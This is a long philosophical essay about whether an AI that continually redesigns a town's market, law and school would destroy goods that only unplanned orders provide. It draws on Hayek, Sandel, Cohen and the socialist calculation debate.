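# Planned and spontaneous social order in an AI-optimized civilization

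## Planned order, spontaneous order and a society optimized by AI

A spontaneous order is a regular pattern in society that results from many people's actions without any of them designing it. Languages, markets and the older neighbourhoods of most cities are standard examples, as is the common law, which judges built up case by case. A planned order, such as an army, a hospital or a railway timetable, is an arrangement that someone designed and directs toward chosen purposes. Every society has both, and social theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about how far planning can go before it destroys something that unplanned processes provided.

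For most of that time, the dispute had a practical limit because no planner could run a whole society in detail. Capable AI may remove that limit. If AI systems continually redesigned a society's main institutions, and did it well, would people lose goods that only unplanned, decentralized processes produce? Some reasons to think so come from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who defends the worth of what comes to us unchosen. Others come from the economist Friedrich Hayek, the best-known defender of spontaneous order, and the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how grand schemes of state planning fail.

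### One town

Take an imagined town of some twenty thousand people, with a market street, a court and a school.

Nobody planned the market street. Carts slowed down for a bridge, stalls gathered there, and the stalls became shops. The baker opens at five because the dairy's night shift ends then, and a café moved in next door to catch the baker's customers. The hardware shops stand in a row at the far end, and no one remembers why. A king founded the court, but much of the law it applies grew out of judges' rulings. A judge once settled a quarrel over a shared wall, the next judge followed that ruling, and after two centuries the town had a law of walls that no legislature had passed. The school is mostly planned. A board founded it to teach reading and arithmetic and still sets the timetable, but the playground games, the slang and the custom of older children walking younger ones home did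 not come from the board.

Suppose an AI now takes charge of redesign. Each month it reviews the market street, moves the baker to a unit with better delivery access and sets rents so that the mix of shops fits forecast demand. It rewrites the law of walls whenever past disputes suggest that a different rule would reduce them, and it drafts the court's judgments. At the school, it regroups the classes every term and assigns older children to walk with younger ones on the same route. Each change does some measurable good. Bread is cheaper, disputes end sooner and the children read better. Some residents still feel that something has been lost, but it is hard to say what, or whether the feeling is more than nostalgia.

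### From Ferguson to Hayek

The classic formula for undesigned order comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson's *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). Nations, he wrote, stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his examples, the man who first claimed a field and meant to leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, nor did the first man to follow a leader see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy people would later use as a pretext for seizing his goods. Ferguson also distrusted stories about great founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus, because people readily credit someone with designing what was only an outcome.

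Permanent subordination, as in Ferguson's example of the leader, is as much an undesigned order as civil law is. The word "spontaneous" describes only how a pattern came about, so it also applies to residential segregation that nobody intended.

Two centuries later Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, turned the formula into a theory. He defined an order as a state of affairs in which someone who knows part of the whole can form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of proving correct. For example, a stranger to the town can expect to find bread there in the morning. In a made order, which Hayek also called an organization or *taxis* (Greek for an order of battle), somebody puts the elements in their places or directs their movements. In a grown order, or *kosmos*, the elements arrange themselves as each responds to its own surroundings. A made order can be no more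 complex than its maker can survey, and it serves, or once served, the maker's purpose, but neither limit applies to a grown order.

In his 1964 essay *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1981) points out that nobody can build a crystal by placing each molecule, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one forms. Similarly, iron filings scattered on paper over a magnet form curves whose general shape is predictable, but each filing's position depends on its weight and smoothness and on the roughness of the paper, which nobody knows in full. Unlike filings, people get many of their rules from custom and law, including some they follow but cannot state. Only some kinds of rules make a society possible. If everyone's rule were to attack any stranger or run away from him, behaviour would be perfectly regular, but there would be no society.

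Hayek concluded from this that relying on self-ordering forces can produce a far more complex order than anyone could arrange deliberately, but means giving up some control over the details. A council that wants bread on sale every morning can protect property, enforce contracts and leave the rest to bakers. If it wants a particular baker in a particular unit, it has to issue commands. Hayek thought that isolated commands of this sort always disrupt the wider order, because they rest on different knowledge from that of the people who are adjusting to one another.

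### Four properties that come apart

The phrase "spontaneous order" combines several ideas. In *What Is Spontaneous Order?*, Luban (2019) observes that some definitions are based on how an order functions now and others on how it arose, and he finds neither kind fully coherent. That verdict may be too harsh, but it is a good reason to ask about four properties one at a time instead of asking whether an institution is truly spontaneous.

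An order has an undesigned origin if nobody planned its pattern in advance, and it has dispersed control if many people now make the decisions and none of them can direct the whole. Shearmur (1996), in *Hayek and After*, calls the behaviour behind dispersed control "disaggregated", meaning that people do what makes sense in their own situation and seldom aim at any large-scale result. Either property can exist without the other. If one landlord buys all of an unplanned market street and changes nothing for a year, the street still has an undesigned origin but no longer has dispersed control. Conversely, a new town can be planned in advance and then pass to a thousand owners who do as they like.

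An order may also lack a single purpose. Everyone on the market street has purposes, but the street as a whole has none, unlike the school. An order with dispersed control can still have a single purpose. Volunteers searching a moor for a lost child, for example, may each choose their own path while sharing the same goal.

Last, the results may be unforeseen. This property is the easiest to confuse with the rest, because undesigned things often surprise people. But planned things, such as road schemes, often surprise people too, and a path worn across a lawn between two doors is predictable even though nobody designed it.

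The differences matter because an AI could remove one property and leave the others. A system that forecast every event on the market street but did not intervene would end the surprises, at least for people who read the forecasts, but the shopkeepers would still make decisions as before.

### Hard cases

A natural language seems to be a purely spontaneous order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes language as a process of unending mutual adjustment, in which no language is optimally efficient but each is well adapted to its speakers' needs. Esperanto began as a planned language, which Ludwik Zamenhof designed and published in 1887. Its speakers have since coined their own words and idioms, and some have raised children in it, so control over the language is now largely dispersed. This fits Hayek's view that an order can be spontaneous even if all its rules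 were deliberately designed, because what people do under the rules depends on circumstances the designer could not know.

Law is an even more mixed case, since a legal code has authors and a date but the common law mostly does not. According to Barry (1982), Hayek conceded that a code may be more certain than judge-made law, but thought this advantage worthless if it leads people to believe that only what the statutes state has the force of law. An evolved legal order also contains rules that nobody has yet put into words. Hayek accepted that evolved law sometimes needs correction by legislation, so even he did not treat the contrast between planned and spontaneous law as absolute.

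In a debate introduced by Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued that the United States Constitution looks designed when examined up close, but seems to have grown when seen as one episode in the long history of the common law. This is a problem for defining spontaneous order by its undesigned origin, because whether an order looks designed depends on how much of its history one considers. It is less of a problem for defining spontaneous order by dispersed control, because at any date one can ask who has the power to change the rules and how much each of them can change alone.

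Hayek classed firms, farms, families and governments as organizations within a wider spontaneous order. But managers of a large firm govern largely by rules rather than specific commands, because they want their staff to use knowledge that the managers lack. In the most complex organizations, the people at the top decide little by command beyond the general aim and who does what. Daniel Klein, replying to Sandefur in Cato Unbound's *Liberty between the Lines in a Modernist Age* (2009), accepted that the contrast between central and non-central control applies to tasks within a firm, and even to skaters in a rink. He added that Hayek's "spontaneous" often just means freer. Dispersed control is therefore a matter of degree, though a firm still differs from a market because it has a purpose and someone entitled to change everything, even if that person rarely does.

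Ferguson's formula mentions only human action. Elaine Sternberg, in *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order*, treats it as a shorthand that fits institutions, which leaves room for spontaneous orders among other kinds of agent. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) produced one in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. At every step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the record of its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not say that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

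The whole group still settled on a single letter, by about round 15 with three of the four models and later with the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Bias as well as chance influenced which convention won. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents of one model with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to even to count as a preference. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). But they responded differently to equivalent histories with Q and M swapped, and by the third interaction the share choosing M had risen to 56.3%. Further pairings amplified this lean until M was the more likely convention. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias.

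The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn a settled convention, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in similar experiments with people. With one model, the group abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

The experimenters designed the scoring but nobody designed the outcome, so the case resembles Esperanto more than English. The agents had control, and none of them had an aim for the group. Anyone who had studied a model's bias could have made a sensible guess about the letter, but the convention would still have been no one's decision. The result is weak evidence about markets or courts, because the stakes were trivial, the pairing was random, and 24 copies of one model may not be 24 minds in any interesting sense. The planted agents are troubling because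 a planner could use them to steer an order that seems entirely spontaneous to its members. Where 2% sufficed, in groups of 48, a single agent could change the convention for the rest.

### The supposed planner

In an AI-optimized civilization, capable AI continually designs and revises a society's main institutions to raise a stated measure of how well things go. The terms need precise definitions because a vague description of the planner can be used to support any conclusion.

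In the town, the AI has authority over both general rules and particular decisions. It may change the law of leases or decide which shop gets which unit, and it can revise either at any time. An AI that could set only general rules, and had to leave the results alone, would be much closer to the legislator Hayek approved of. Residents choose where to shop, whether to sue and what to tell their children. The AI does not command them, but they make these choices within arrangements it has made.

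The AI maximizes a single published index, which combines the residents' health, income, safety, schooling and reported satisfaction at fixed weights. It considers anything else only to the extent that it affects the index. The residents set this aim through an elected council and can amend it at elections. The AI pursues the aim honestly and has no aims of its own.

That last assumption sets aside two grave dangers, that the AI will pursue the wrong goal and that a ruler will capture it. But a person who objected to the planner only on those grounds would have to welcome it once it proved trustworthy, and critics of planning usually have further objections.

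How much information the AI would have remains open. It could range from the records a town already keeps to everything relevant, including accurate predictions of what will follow. Hayek, who was writing about human planners, thought that even the weaker kind of planner was impossible for a whole society. He wrote that no fully planned society of any complexity exists, and that if someone did organize one it would be primitive, because its design could use only the facts that one mind could digest. The planning mind would soon become primitive too, without other minds acting and learning around it. His argument rests on the knowledge problem, his claim that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among people and can never be given whole to one mind.

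### What governments have handed over by 2026

Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by an OECD working group of officials, describes a move from tools that answer questions to "agentic" systems that plan their own steps and act, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries.

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move 50% of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, and to redesign policies and procedures around what the AI can do, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid, said that AI would also evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time, which is close to the continual revision supposed above. The president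 issued the directive, and the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new systems. The launch in May was more modest. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* lists four agents, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, and mostly describes them as helping staff with work they already do.

Albania shows a similar gap between ambition and practice. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, has spoken of running public procurement entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's news report *Rama*. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), from the news site Albeu.com, reports that in November 2026 he presented a new centralized procurement model in which Diella, the AI system that the government calls a minister, helps businesses. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information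 Agency, says that technology will support every stage of the process but people will still make the decisions.

None of these systems runs a whole market, court or school. The Emirati plan's wording comes closest to that, but the gains it promises are lower costs and faster, more efficient services. Those gains measure how well a government performs, and a society can do badly in many other ways even when its government performs well.

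### Two kinds of loss

Back in the town, the AI moves the baker and the café closes. The AI had no information showing that the café depended on customers from the baker's queue. With a count of who walks where at five in the morning, it would have kept the two together. Much criticism of planning concerns losses like this one, and better AI weakens that criticism.

Other losses might remain however much the planner improved. Suppose the shopkeepers are proud of the market street because they made it what it is. If the AI planned the same street, down to the row of hardware shops, they would have no grounds for that pride, and nothing the AI could learn would change that.

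The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes information that is difficult to collect from information that does not exist until people trade. On its reading of Hayek, prices are the second kind, because there is no fact about what a loaf should cost until buyers and sellers have met and made up their minds. Collecting more data before then would not help the AI. It could let people trade and then record the prices, but it would no longer be planning that part of the town's life.

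The test is therefore whether the loss would disappear as the AI's knowledge and foresight improved, assuming it kept planning the institution. If the loss would shrink toward nothing, as with the café, that is a reason to build a better planner or wait for one. But if some of it would remain however good the planner became, there is reason to leave the institution alone. The shopkeepers' pride looks like a loss that would remain, but a defender of the AI can reply that pride is a feeling, so it shows up in reported satisfaction, which the index already counts.

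## The value of what nobody chose, from children to institutions

There may be reason to leave a good thing alone even when somebody could improve it. In a well-known argument about children, *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) asked what would be wrong with choosing a child's traits if the technology were safe and open to everyone. One of his test cases was MicroSort, a sperm-sorting technique that a clinic in Virginia offered only to couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of. The technique discards no embryos, and the clinic's rule keeps parents from using it to have only boys, so two common objections to sex selection do not apply. Sandel also set aside the objection that designing children takes away their freedom, because no child chooses its own genes.

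Sandel thought there remained an objection concerning the parents. Ordinarily they cannot choose what kind of child they get, and they love the child anyway. This teaches them what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden", or to what comes to us without our choosing or controlling it. Parents who select traits show a drive to mastery, and they miss the humility they would have learned from not choosing. Sandel thought this would disfigure their relationship with the child even if they never became tyrants and the child did well.

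Sandel saw no affront to nature in curing a sick child, and he thought parents should develop their children's talents. May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms the child as it is, from transforming love, which seeks the child's good, and holds that each goes wrong without the other. Sandel found too much transforming love in parents who rely on tutors and tennis camps as well as in those who would use genetics. He was therefore criticizing a disposition that people can have whatever tools they use.

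### From the nursery to the town

Sandel wrote that openness to the unbidden is worth having in the wider world as well as in families. He has also described having character as knowing that "I move in a history I neither summon nor command", a line quoted by McCann (2002), in *F. A. Hayek*. It is a short step from there to an argument about institutions:

1. It is good for people to appreciate things that are not their own doing.
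2. The drive to mastery wears that appreciation away.
3. The institutions people inherit are unchosen, much as a child's traits are.
4. So a society that redesigns all its institutions loses some of that good.

Each step is open to doubt, starting with whether anyone without religious belief has reason to accept that such appreciation is good.

### Gifts without givers

Sandel calls talents and children gifts. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objected that a gift needs a giver, and that nature cannot be one. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, Hauskeller (2011) replies that a gift needs no giver, because a gift is something good that we had no right to, could easily have gone without, and now ought to look after. People feel grateful for their health, or for being able to walk, without thanking anyone. Hauskeller thinks this feeling is more basic than gratitude toward people,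 because someone who never saw a good as undeserved could not be grateful to a benefactor either.

On this reading, giftedness is an attitude that doesn't depend on God, and it is worth keeping because life goes better with it. People who have it feel more at home in the world and are more willing to share what they have. Losing it leaves people worse off but is not a moral failing.

Kahane (2011) argues in *Mastery Without Mystery* that anyone who sees an indifferent universe as a gift has slipped back into religion, and that honestly facing what nobody intended is more likely to bring anxiety than gratitude. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also holds that gratitude is strictly owed to someone, so an unbeliever's thanks for being alive can only be a metaphor. But he says believers and unbelievers can both be properly grateful for inherited institutions, since earlier generations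 built them and passed them on.

Caplan's objection is therefore weaker when applied to a court than to the colour of a child's eyes. The townspeople can be grateful to their dead judges for their rulings, but no judge set out to make the law of walls as a whole, so being grateful for that law still requires something like Hauskeller's gratitude without a giver.

### Plagues, famines and the merely given

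Leon Kass, a bioethicist who shares Sandel's distrust of enhancement, pointed out that smallpox and malaria are also unchosen, so the fact that something is unchosen cannot tell us whether to keep it. Hauskeller answers that Kass has confused the given with the gifted. A disease is given, but a gift must be good, or at least seem good to us. The same answer applies to famine and to the permanent subordination that Ferguson traced to the first man who followed a leader.

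This answer has a drawback. If only good institutions count as gifts, somebody must first decide which ones are good, and people can't decide that just by appreciating them. The town already has the AI's index to judge them by, so the AI could promise to leave every good institution alone and rework only the bad ones.

The AI could not keep that promise while maximizing the index. Hauskeller's discussion of Voltaire's saying that the better is the enemy of the good helps explain why. A person who always has a better version in mind starts to see what he already has as worse. Hauskeller's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast of a music that will be to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, the background music of shops and lifts. The AI makes this kind of comparison every month for every institution in town, so even an institution that is good enough becomes a candidate for change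 if a better replacement is available.

### Does control make people less humble?

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel that supporters of enhancement do not normally want mastery, and that even a bad motive would not make a good act wrong. Hauskeller accepts that motives are largely irrelevant. He reads the drive to mastery as a habit of a whole culture, which people can express and strengthen without feeling it. This reading fits the town, where the residents want only cheaper bread and fewer quarrels.

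Kahane doubts that mastery causes the damage. He thinks Sandel has confused it with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on what one wants. Someone who tries to produce a good result submits to standards he did not invent and works with material that resists him. Parents who used fertility treatment to have a healthier or more able child would face an unpleasant, uncertain process and a heavy responsibility. Kahane expects this to make them more aware of what lies outside their control.

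He may well be right about those parents, but the AI does the struggling for the town's residents, who vote on the index and receive the results. Kahane himself describes a spoiled child whose every wish comes true at once and who loses sight of limits that are still there. Residents who complain about the street in March and find it rearranged by April are more like that child than the hard-pressed parents.

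The strength of this effect is a question for psychology. Sandel mostly gives examples, such as parents bent on raising champions and a tripling of Ritalin prescriptions for young Americans in about ten years. These show ambition, but they do not show that control makes people less humble. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that even in a world full of enhancements people would lack control over plenty of things, which in the town would include weather, illness and teenagers' behavior. Kahane adds that science can teach the same lesson as parenthood. Hauskeller replies that what matters is whether people stay inclined to notice what they cannot control, not how much of it there is. That is a fair point, but it does not establish how large the loss would be.

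### Are institutions unbidden?

A child's genes come from a kind of lottery, whereas people made every institution. Kahane distinguishes what is unbidden relative to particular people from what is absolutely unbidden, which happens independently of anyone's agency. When a speaker cancels at the last minute, the cancellation is unbidden relative to the organizers, although the speaker chose it. No institution is absolutely unbidden, but every institution is unbidden relative to the people born under it, just as a baby in the town did not choose the law of walls.

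But the AI's institutions also pass the relative test. The baker who learns that he is moving to another unit neither chose nor controlled the move. He may get more practice in accepting the unexpected than his grandfather did.

Ferguson's formula suggests an intermediate sense of "unbidden", in which people chose each ruling and each stall but nobody chose the pattern they add up to. The market street, the law of walls and the playground games are unbidden in this sense, but the school timetable is not. The street stops being unbidden once the AI has planned it, because the AI has then chosen the pattern. Sandel's argument needs this sense to count against the AI, but the argument then protects only part of what people inherit. It doesn't cover hospitals, legal codes or most constitutions.

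McPherson uses a broader definition. His "cultural-political given" is whatever earlier generations built up and handed on, including political institutions, moral precepts and neighbourhoods, and he does not ask whether anyone designed them. By that definition, a planned school can be as much an inheritance as the town's slang. A law the AI wrote could also become one if the AI left it in place long enough. But the AI revises its laws month by month, so the next generation would inherit little except the habit of revising them. On McPherson's view, continual revision could do harm that a single act of design, even a sweeping one, would not.

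Children and institutions also differ in a way that does not depend on how the unbidden is defined. Parents owe a child accepting love because the child is a person. A council that rewrites the law of walls rejects nobody, since the law is not a person. Sandel's concern for the bond between parent and child has no counterpart here, so extending his argument to institutions can rest only on his concern for the designers' character.

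Kahane's last objection is that protecting the unbidden on purpose is itself a form of mastery. A council that bars the AI from the market street to keep the street unplanned is trying to control the town's future. He suspects that many opponents of enhancement really want "a very predictable and familiar kind of unpredictability". That is probably true of some people who love old streets. But the council makes only one decision, to keep out of the street, and it doesn't choose which shops open afterwards.

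The argument from humility, then, gives the town a reason for restraint, though nobody knows how strong that reason is. It does not give the town a reason to keep any particular street or law, since people could learn the same humility from other unplanned things.

### Keeping good things when better ones are on offer

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping particular valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues against the view that only the amount of value matters, which implies that the more valuable replacement is always preferable. Cohen was a socialist and did not apply this conservatism to questions of justice, so his argument does not defend unjust institutions.

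Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates both. Suppose Michelangelo could have broken up his David and used its rare material for a statue of Eve that everyone agreed would be finer. On Cohen's view, he should have left David alone. Or suppose a family has an old, arthritic dog, and a friend offers them a livelier puppy, which they can take only if they put the old dog down. They have reason to refuse even if the puppy would make a better pet. This bias toward keeping what they have can be outweighed, for instance if the old dog is blind and in pain, but the family should still regret losing the dog.

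Cohen's own example was All Souls, the Oxford college where he taught. He thought there was some reason not to replace it with a better college, simply because it exists and is valuable. The town's residents likewise have some reason to keep the law of walls even if the AI's version would prevent more disputes, and this reason does not depend on anyone's humility.

Cohen's argument also applies whether or not anybody planned the thing. All Souls, for instance, had founders. The argument would justify keeping the school timetable as much as the playground games, and it would justify keeping a good law of walls once the AI had written one. Cohen's reason against replacing things bears on an AI that never stops replacing them, but he gives no reason to prefer institutions that nobody designed.

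Later writers have asked what the bias rests on. Pugh and his co-authors change the example so that Michelangelo has kept David, has just finished Eve from leftover material, and now wants to break Eve up to make something even better. Far fewer people would object, which suggests that people object to destroying David mainly because of its long history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the attachments people form to the things in their lives, which are painful to sever. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value, though there may still seem to be more reason to preserve such things than to create new ones.

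All three proposals help the planner. The index already measures some of the pain of lost attachments, and the council could add a weight for historical significance. Cohen's bias can be outweighed by a large enough gain, so an AI with suitable weights could act much as he wanted. Whether an exact copy with a different history would be worth less is a separate question.

A third strand in Cohen's conservatism was the idea that we must accept some things as given. According to McPherson, he called an attitude of universal mastery repugnant and "at the limit, insane", but thought the subject too deep to explore in that essay. McPherson fills in the reasoning by arguing that if everything is open to remaking, nothing outside our will matters enough to limit it, and it is then hard to see why any of our choices should matter. Kahane answers that nobody will ever be in that position, because the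 laws of nature, logic and morality are not up to us. The residents of the town are certainly not in it, so the danger McPherson describes is remote.

### Respect that depends on ignorance

People who defend old institutions often fail to distinguish two reasons for respecting them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, separates the two in his essay "On green". He borrows the colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which green stands for nature and tradition and blue for knowledge. By "green-according-to-blue" he means respect for the given as a precaution, because we had better not meddle with a system too complex for us to understand. A standard example is Chesterton's fence, named after G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. The town's row of hardware shops is such a fence as long as no one remembers why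 the shops are there.

The AI should become less cautious as it learns more. If it discovered that the shops had gathered around a blacksmith who died long ago, and that nothing now depended on their being close together, precaution would no longer be a reason to keep the row.

Carlsmith thinks there is more to green than this. It strikes him as wrong to casually cut down an ancient redwood for timber, because he feels a respect for the tree itself that he cannot fully explain. He isn't thinking of a vaccine that the forest might yield or of other people's enjoyment, and he finds it strained to say that the tree has rights. He expects the need for green to shrink "maybe somewhat" as AI brings knowledge and power, but he suspects that people with such powers will need its virtues all the more.

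He admits that he seems to respect things for their size, age and charisma, which look like arbitrary grounds. We also can't decide what to leave alone by appealing to nature, because whatever people do, including felling the redwood, is part of nature too. He concedes that the attitude may never become both coherent and compelling, and his best guess is that much of the value of a good future lies in more radical change.

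Respecting something for its own sake is even harder to justify when it is a law of leases, which is not alive. Carlsmith's most useful suggestion here is that the past may be part of who people are, so discarding it would mean losing part of themselves. This is close to what Sandel means by a history that we neither summon nor command. It gives people a reason to keep a link with their past, but it doesn't establish how much of the past they need to keep.

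### Where Sandel and Hayek part

Hayek's humility is mostly precautionary. In an essay republished in FEE's *Individualism* (2017), he describes an "attitude of humility" toward the impersonal processes through which people help to create things greater than they know, and he traces it to an acute sense of how limited any individual mind is. Sandel's humility has a different source, because the parents who worry him know enough genetics to get the child they want.

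Sandel classes Hayek with the libertarians, whom he accuses of imagining individuals who exist before any society and choose all their own attachments. McCann argues that this misreads Hayek, who believed that society forms the individual. If McCann is right, Hayek and Sandel have more in common than Sandel allows, because both believe that people owe much of what they are to arrangements they never chose.

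Hayek and Cohen draw different lessons from it. In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, Hayek (1960) says that believers in liberty value old institutions "not mainly because they are long established" but because they fit the ideals of a free society. He complains that conservatives admire free growth only in the past and lack the courage to welcome the same undesigned change today. Suppose shoppers in the town came to prefer a new market by the railway and the old street emptied. Hayek opposed using state power to shelter established people from economic change, so on his principles the council should let the street decline, whereas Cohen would have seen a reason to save it.

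Sandel distrusts the market because he thinks markets can corrupt the goods they deal in. His essay compares two American sperm banks. Robert Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980, hoping to breed brilliant children from the sperm of Nobel laureates. California Cryobank, a business with no such mission, accepts fewer than 5% of the men who apply. Its ideal donor is a six-foot graduate with brown eyes, blond hair and dimples, because that is what its customers want. Sandel sees no moral difference between the two, since both make children the products of deliberate design. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had recommended a "genetic supermarket" because no central decision would then fix what future people were like. Sandel replies that choosing children's traits is still willful when nobody is coerced.

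Nozick's supermarket would be a spontaneous order, yet each purchase in it could express the drive to mastery that Sandel fears. Hayek and Sandel would therefore want different things for the town. If the council dismissed the AI and gave the street back to its shopkeepers, Hayek's complaint would be met, but Sandel would still ask whether competition drove the shopkeepers to optimize everything as relentlessly as the AI had. If an AI could know enough to plan the street well, Hayek would lose his reason for humility but keep his case for liberty. For Sandel, the AI's ability would only increase the temptation to mastery.

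## Whether AI could gather the knowledge that Hayek said no planner can have

If the AI had records of every sale and delivery in the town, and enough computing power to use them, would it know enough to plan the market street well? Economists had been debating an older form of this question for twenty-five years when Hayek gave his best-known answer in 1945.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by arguing that a socialist state has no real prices for machines and raw materials, because it owns them all and nobody buys or sells them. Its planners may know that they can build a bridge from steel or from concrete, but they have no common unit for comparing what each would cost the rest of the economy.

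Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would announce a price for each material, raise it if the material ran short and lower it if stocks piled up, and factories would adjust to those prices. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that in the 1960s Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected a computer to solve its equations in under half a second.

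Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that someone who had all the relevant facts could work out the best plan by logic alone. The knowledge problem, he argued, was that nobody could ever have all of them.

### Planning as a calculation

Suppose an economy makes only grain and fuel, and distils the fuel from grain. Growing a tonne of grain uses 0.2 tonnes of grain as seed and 0.4 tonnes of fuel. Making a tonne of fuel uses 0.3 tonnes of grain and 0.1 tonnes of fuel. Households want 60 tonnes of grain and 30 tonnes of fuel.

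Producing exactly 60 and 30 would leave the households short, because making those amounts uses up 21 tonnes of grain and 27 of fuel. Making the extra 21 and 27 uses up another 12.3 and 11.1, and so on in ever smaller rounds. The planner can skip the rounds by solving for the totals, with x₁ for grain and x₂ for fuel:

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 60

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 30

The answer is 105 tonnes of grain and 80 of fuel. Of the grain, 21 tonnes go back into the ground, 24 go to the distilleries and 60 reach the households. Economists write this balance for any number of sectors as x = Ax + d, where x lists total outputs, d lists what households want, and A is a table of how much of each good it takes to make a unit of each good.

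Now suppose that autumn is wet and farmers have to dry their grain, so that a tonne takes 0.5 tonnes of fuel to produce instead of 0.4. The right totals become about 111 and 95. A planner who had not heard about the rain would order 15 tonnes too little fuel, even if he did the algebra correctly.

Most things can also be made in more than one way. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to choose among these ways by linear programming, which finds the plan that maximizes a weighted sum of outputs with the resources available. The method also gives each resource a "shadow price", the amount by which one more unit of it would raise that sum, so planning produces prices even without a market. Hayek thought this was unavoidable, because without a value for each resource, even a single mind in charge of a small economy would have to solve the whole problem again after every small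 change.

### Is the calculation too large?

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) estimates how long a full plan would take to compute. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a good program on a desktop computer of 2012 could solve a linear problem with that many variables in a few minutes. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in two places as two variables. Computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a plan covering a thousand places would take about 30 billion times as long. If the original problem took one second, the full one would take about a thousand years.

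That figure assumes the machines and algorithms of 2012. The formula behind it also gives an upper limit for any linear problem of that size. Most goods in an economy are not used to make most others, and a program might exploit that structure to finish sooner. Shalizi doubted that this would reduce the computation enough, because every industry draws on the same pool of labour. He also argued that faster machines would not remove the difficulty of fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries. When such costs are common, no general method finds the best plan efficiently, and markets can't be relied on to find it either.

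Size is no obstacle to simply balancing inputs and outputs. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) solved a version of the input-output equation x = Ax + d with 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

Governments that tried computer planning first ran into other obstacles, including funding and data quality. Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy in 1962, but the authorities would not pay for it. The Cosmos Institute puts the budget at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Soviet planners who did build models had trouble getting usable data. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) cites a researcher of the period who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling.

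Chile's socialist government began Project Cybersyn in 1971. Factories reported by telex, statistical software picked out unusual figures, and people decided what to do about them. The coup of 1973 ended the project. Neither Glushkov's network nor Cybersyn shows whether a computer could plan an economy well, because the network was never built and Cybersyn was not designed to compute an optimal plan.

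### Hayek's four premises

None of this touches Hayek's main point, which concerned where the numbers in A and d come from. His reply to the planners rests on four premises:

1. The facts that a plan needs are scattered among many people.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words.
3. It goes out of date quickly.
4. Prices carry to each person as much as he needs to know about everyone else's situation.

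If all four hold, people on the spot should make the decisions and let prices coordinate them. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economize, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, adds that the argument presupposes competition and property rights, which make decentralized planning feasible.

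The second premise is usually put in the terms of Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Hayek's own examples in 1945 were mostly of things that people could tell. He mentioned a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and an estate agent who lives off passing opportunities. The shipper could easily say that a ship is half empty, but nobody in a ministry would think to ask, and the ship would have sailed by the time the answer arrived. Statistics could not help, because they have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

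AI makes most of the knowledge Hayek had in mind in 1945 easier to collect. A system that tracks every ship's load as it changes does not have to rely on monthly reports or lump ships together.

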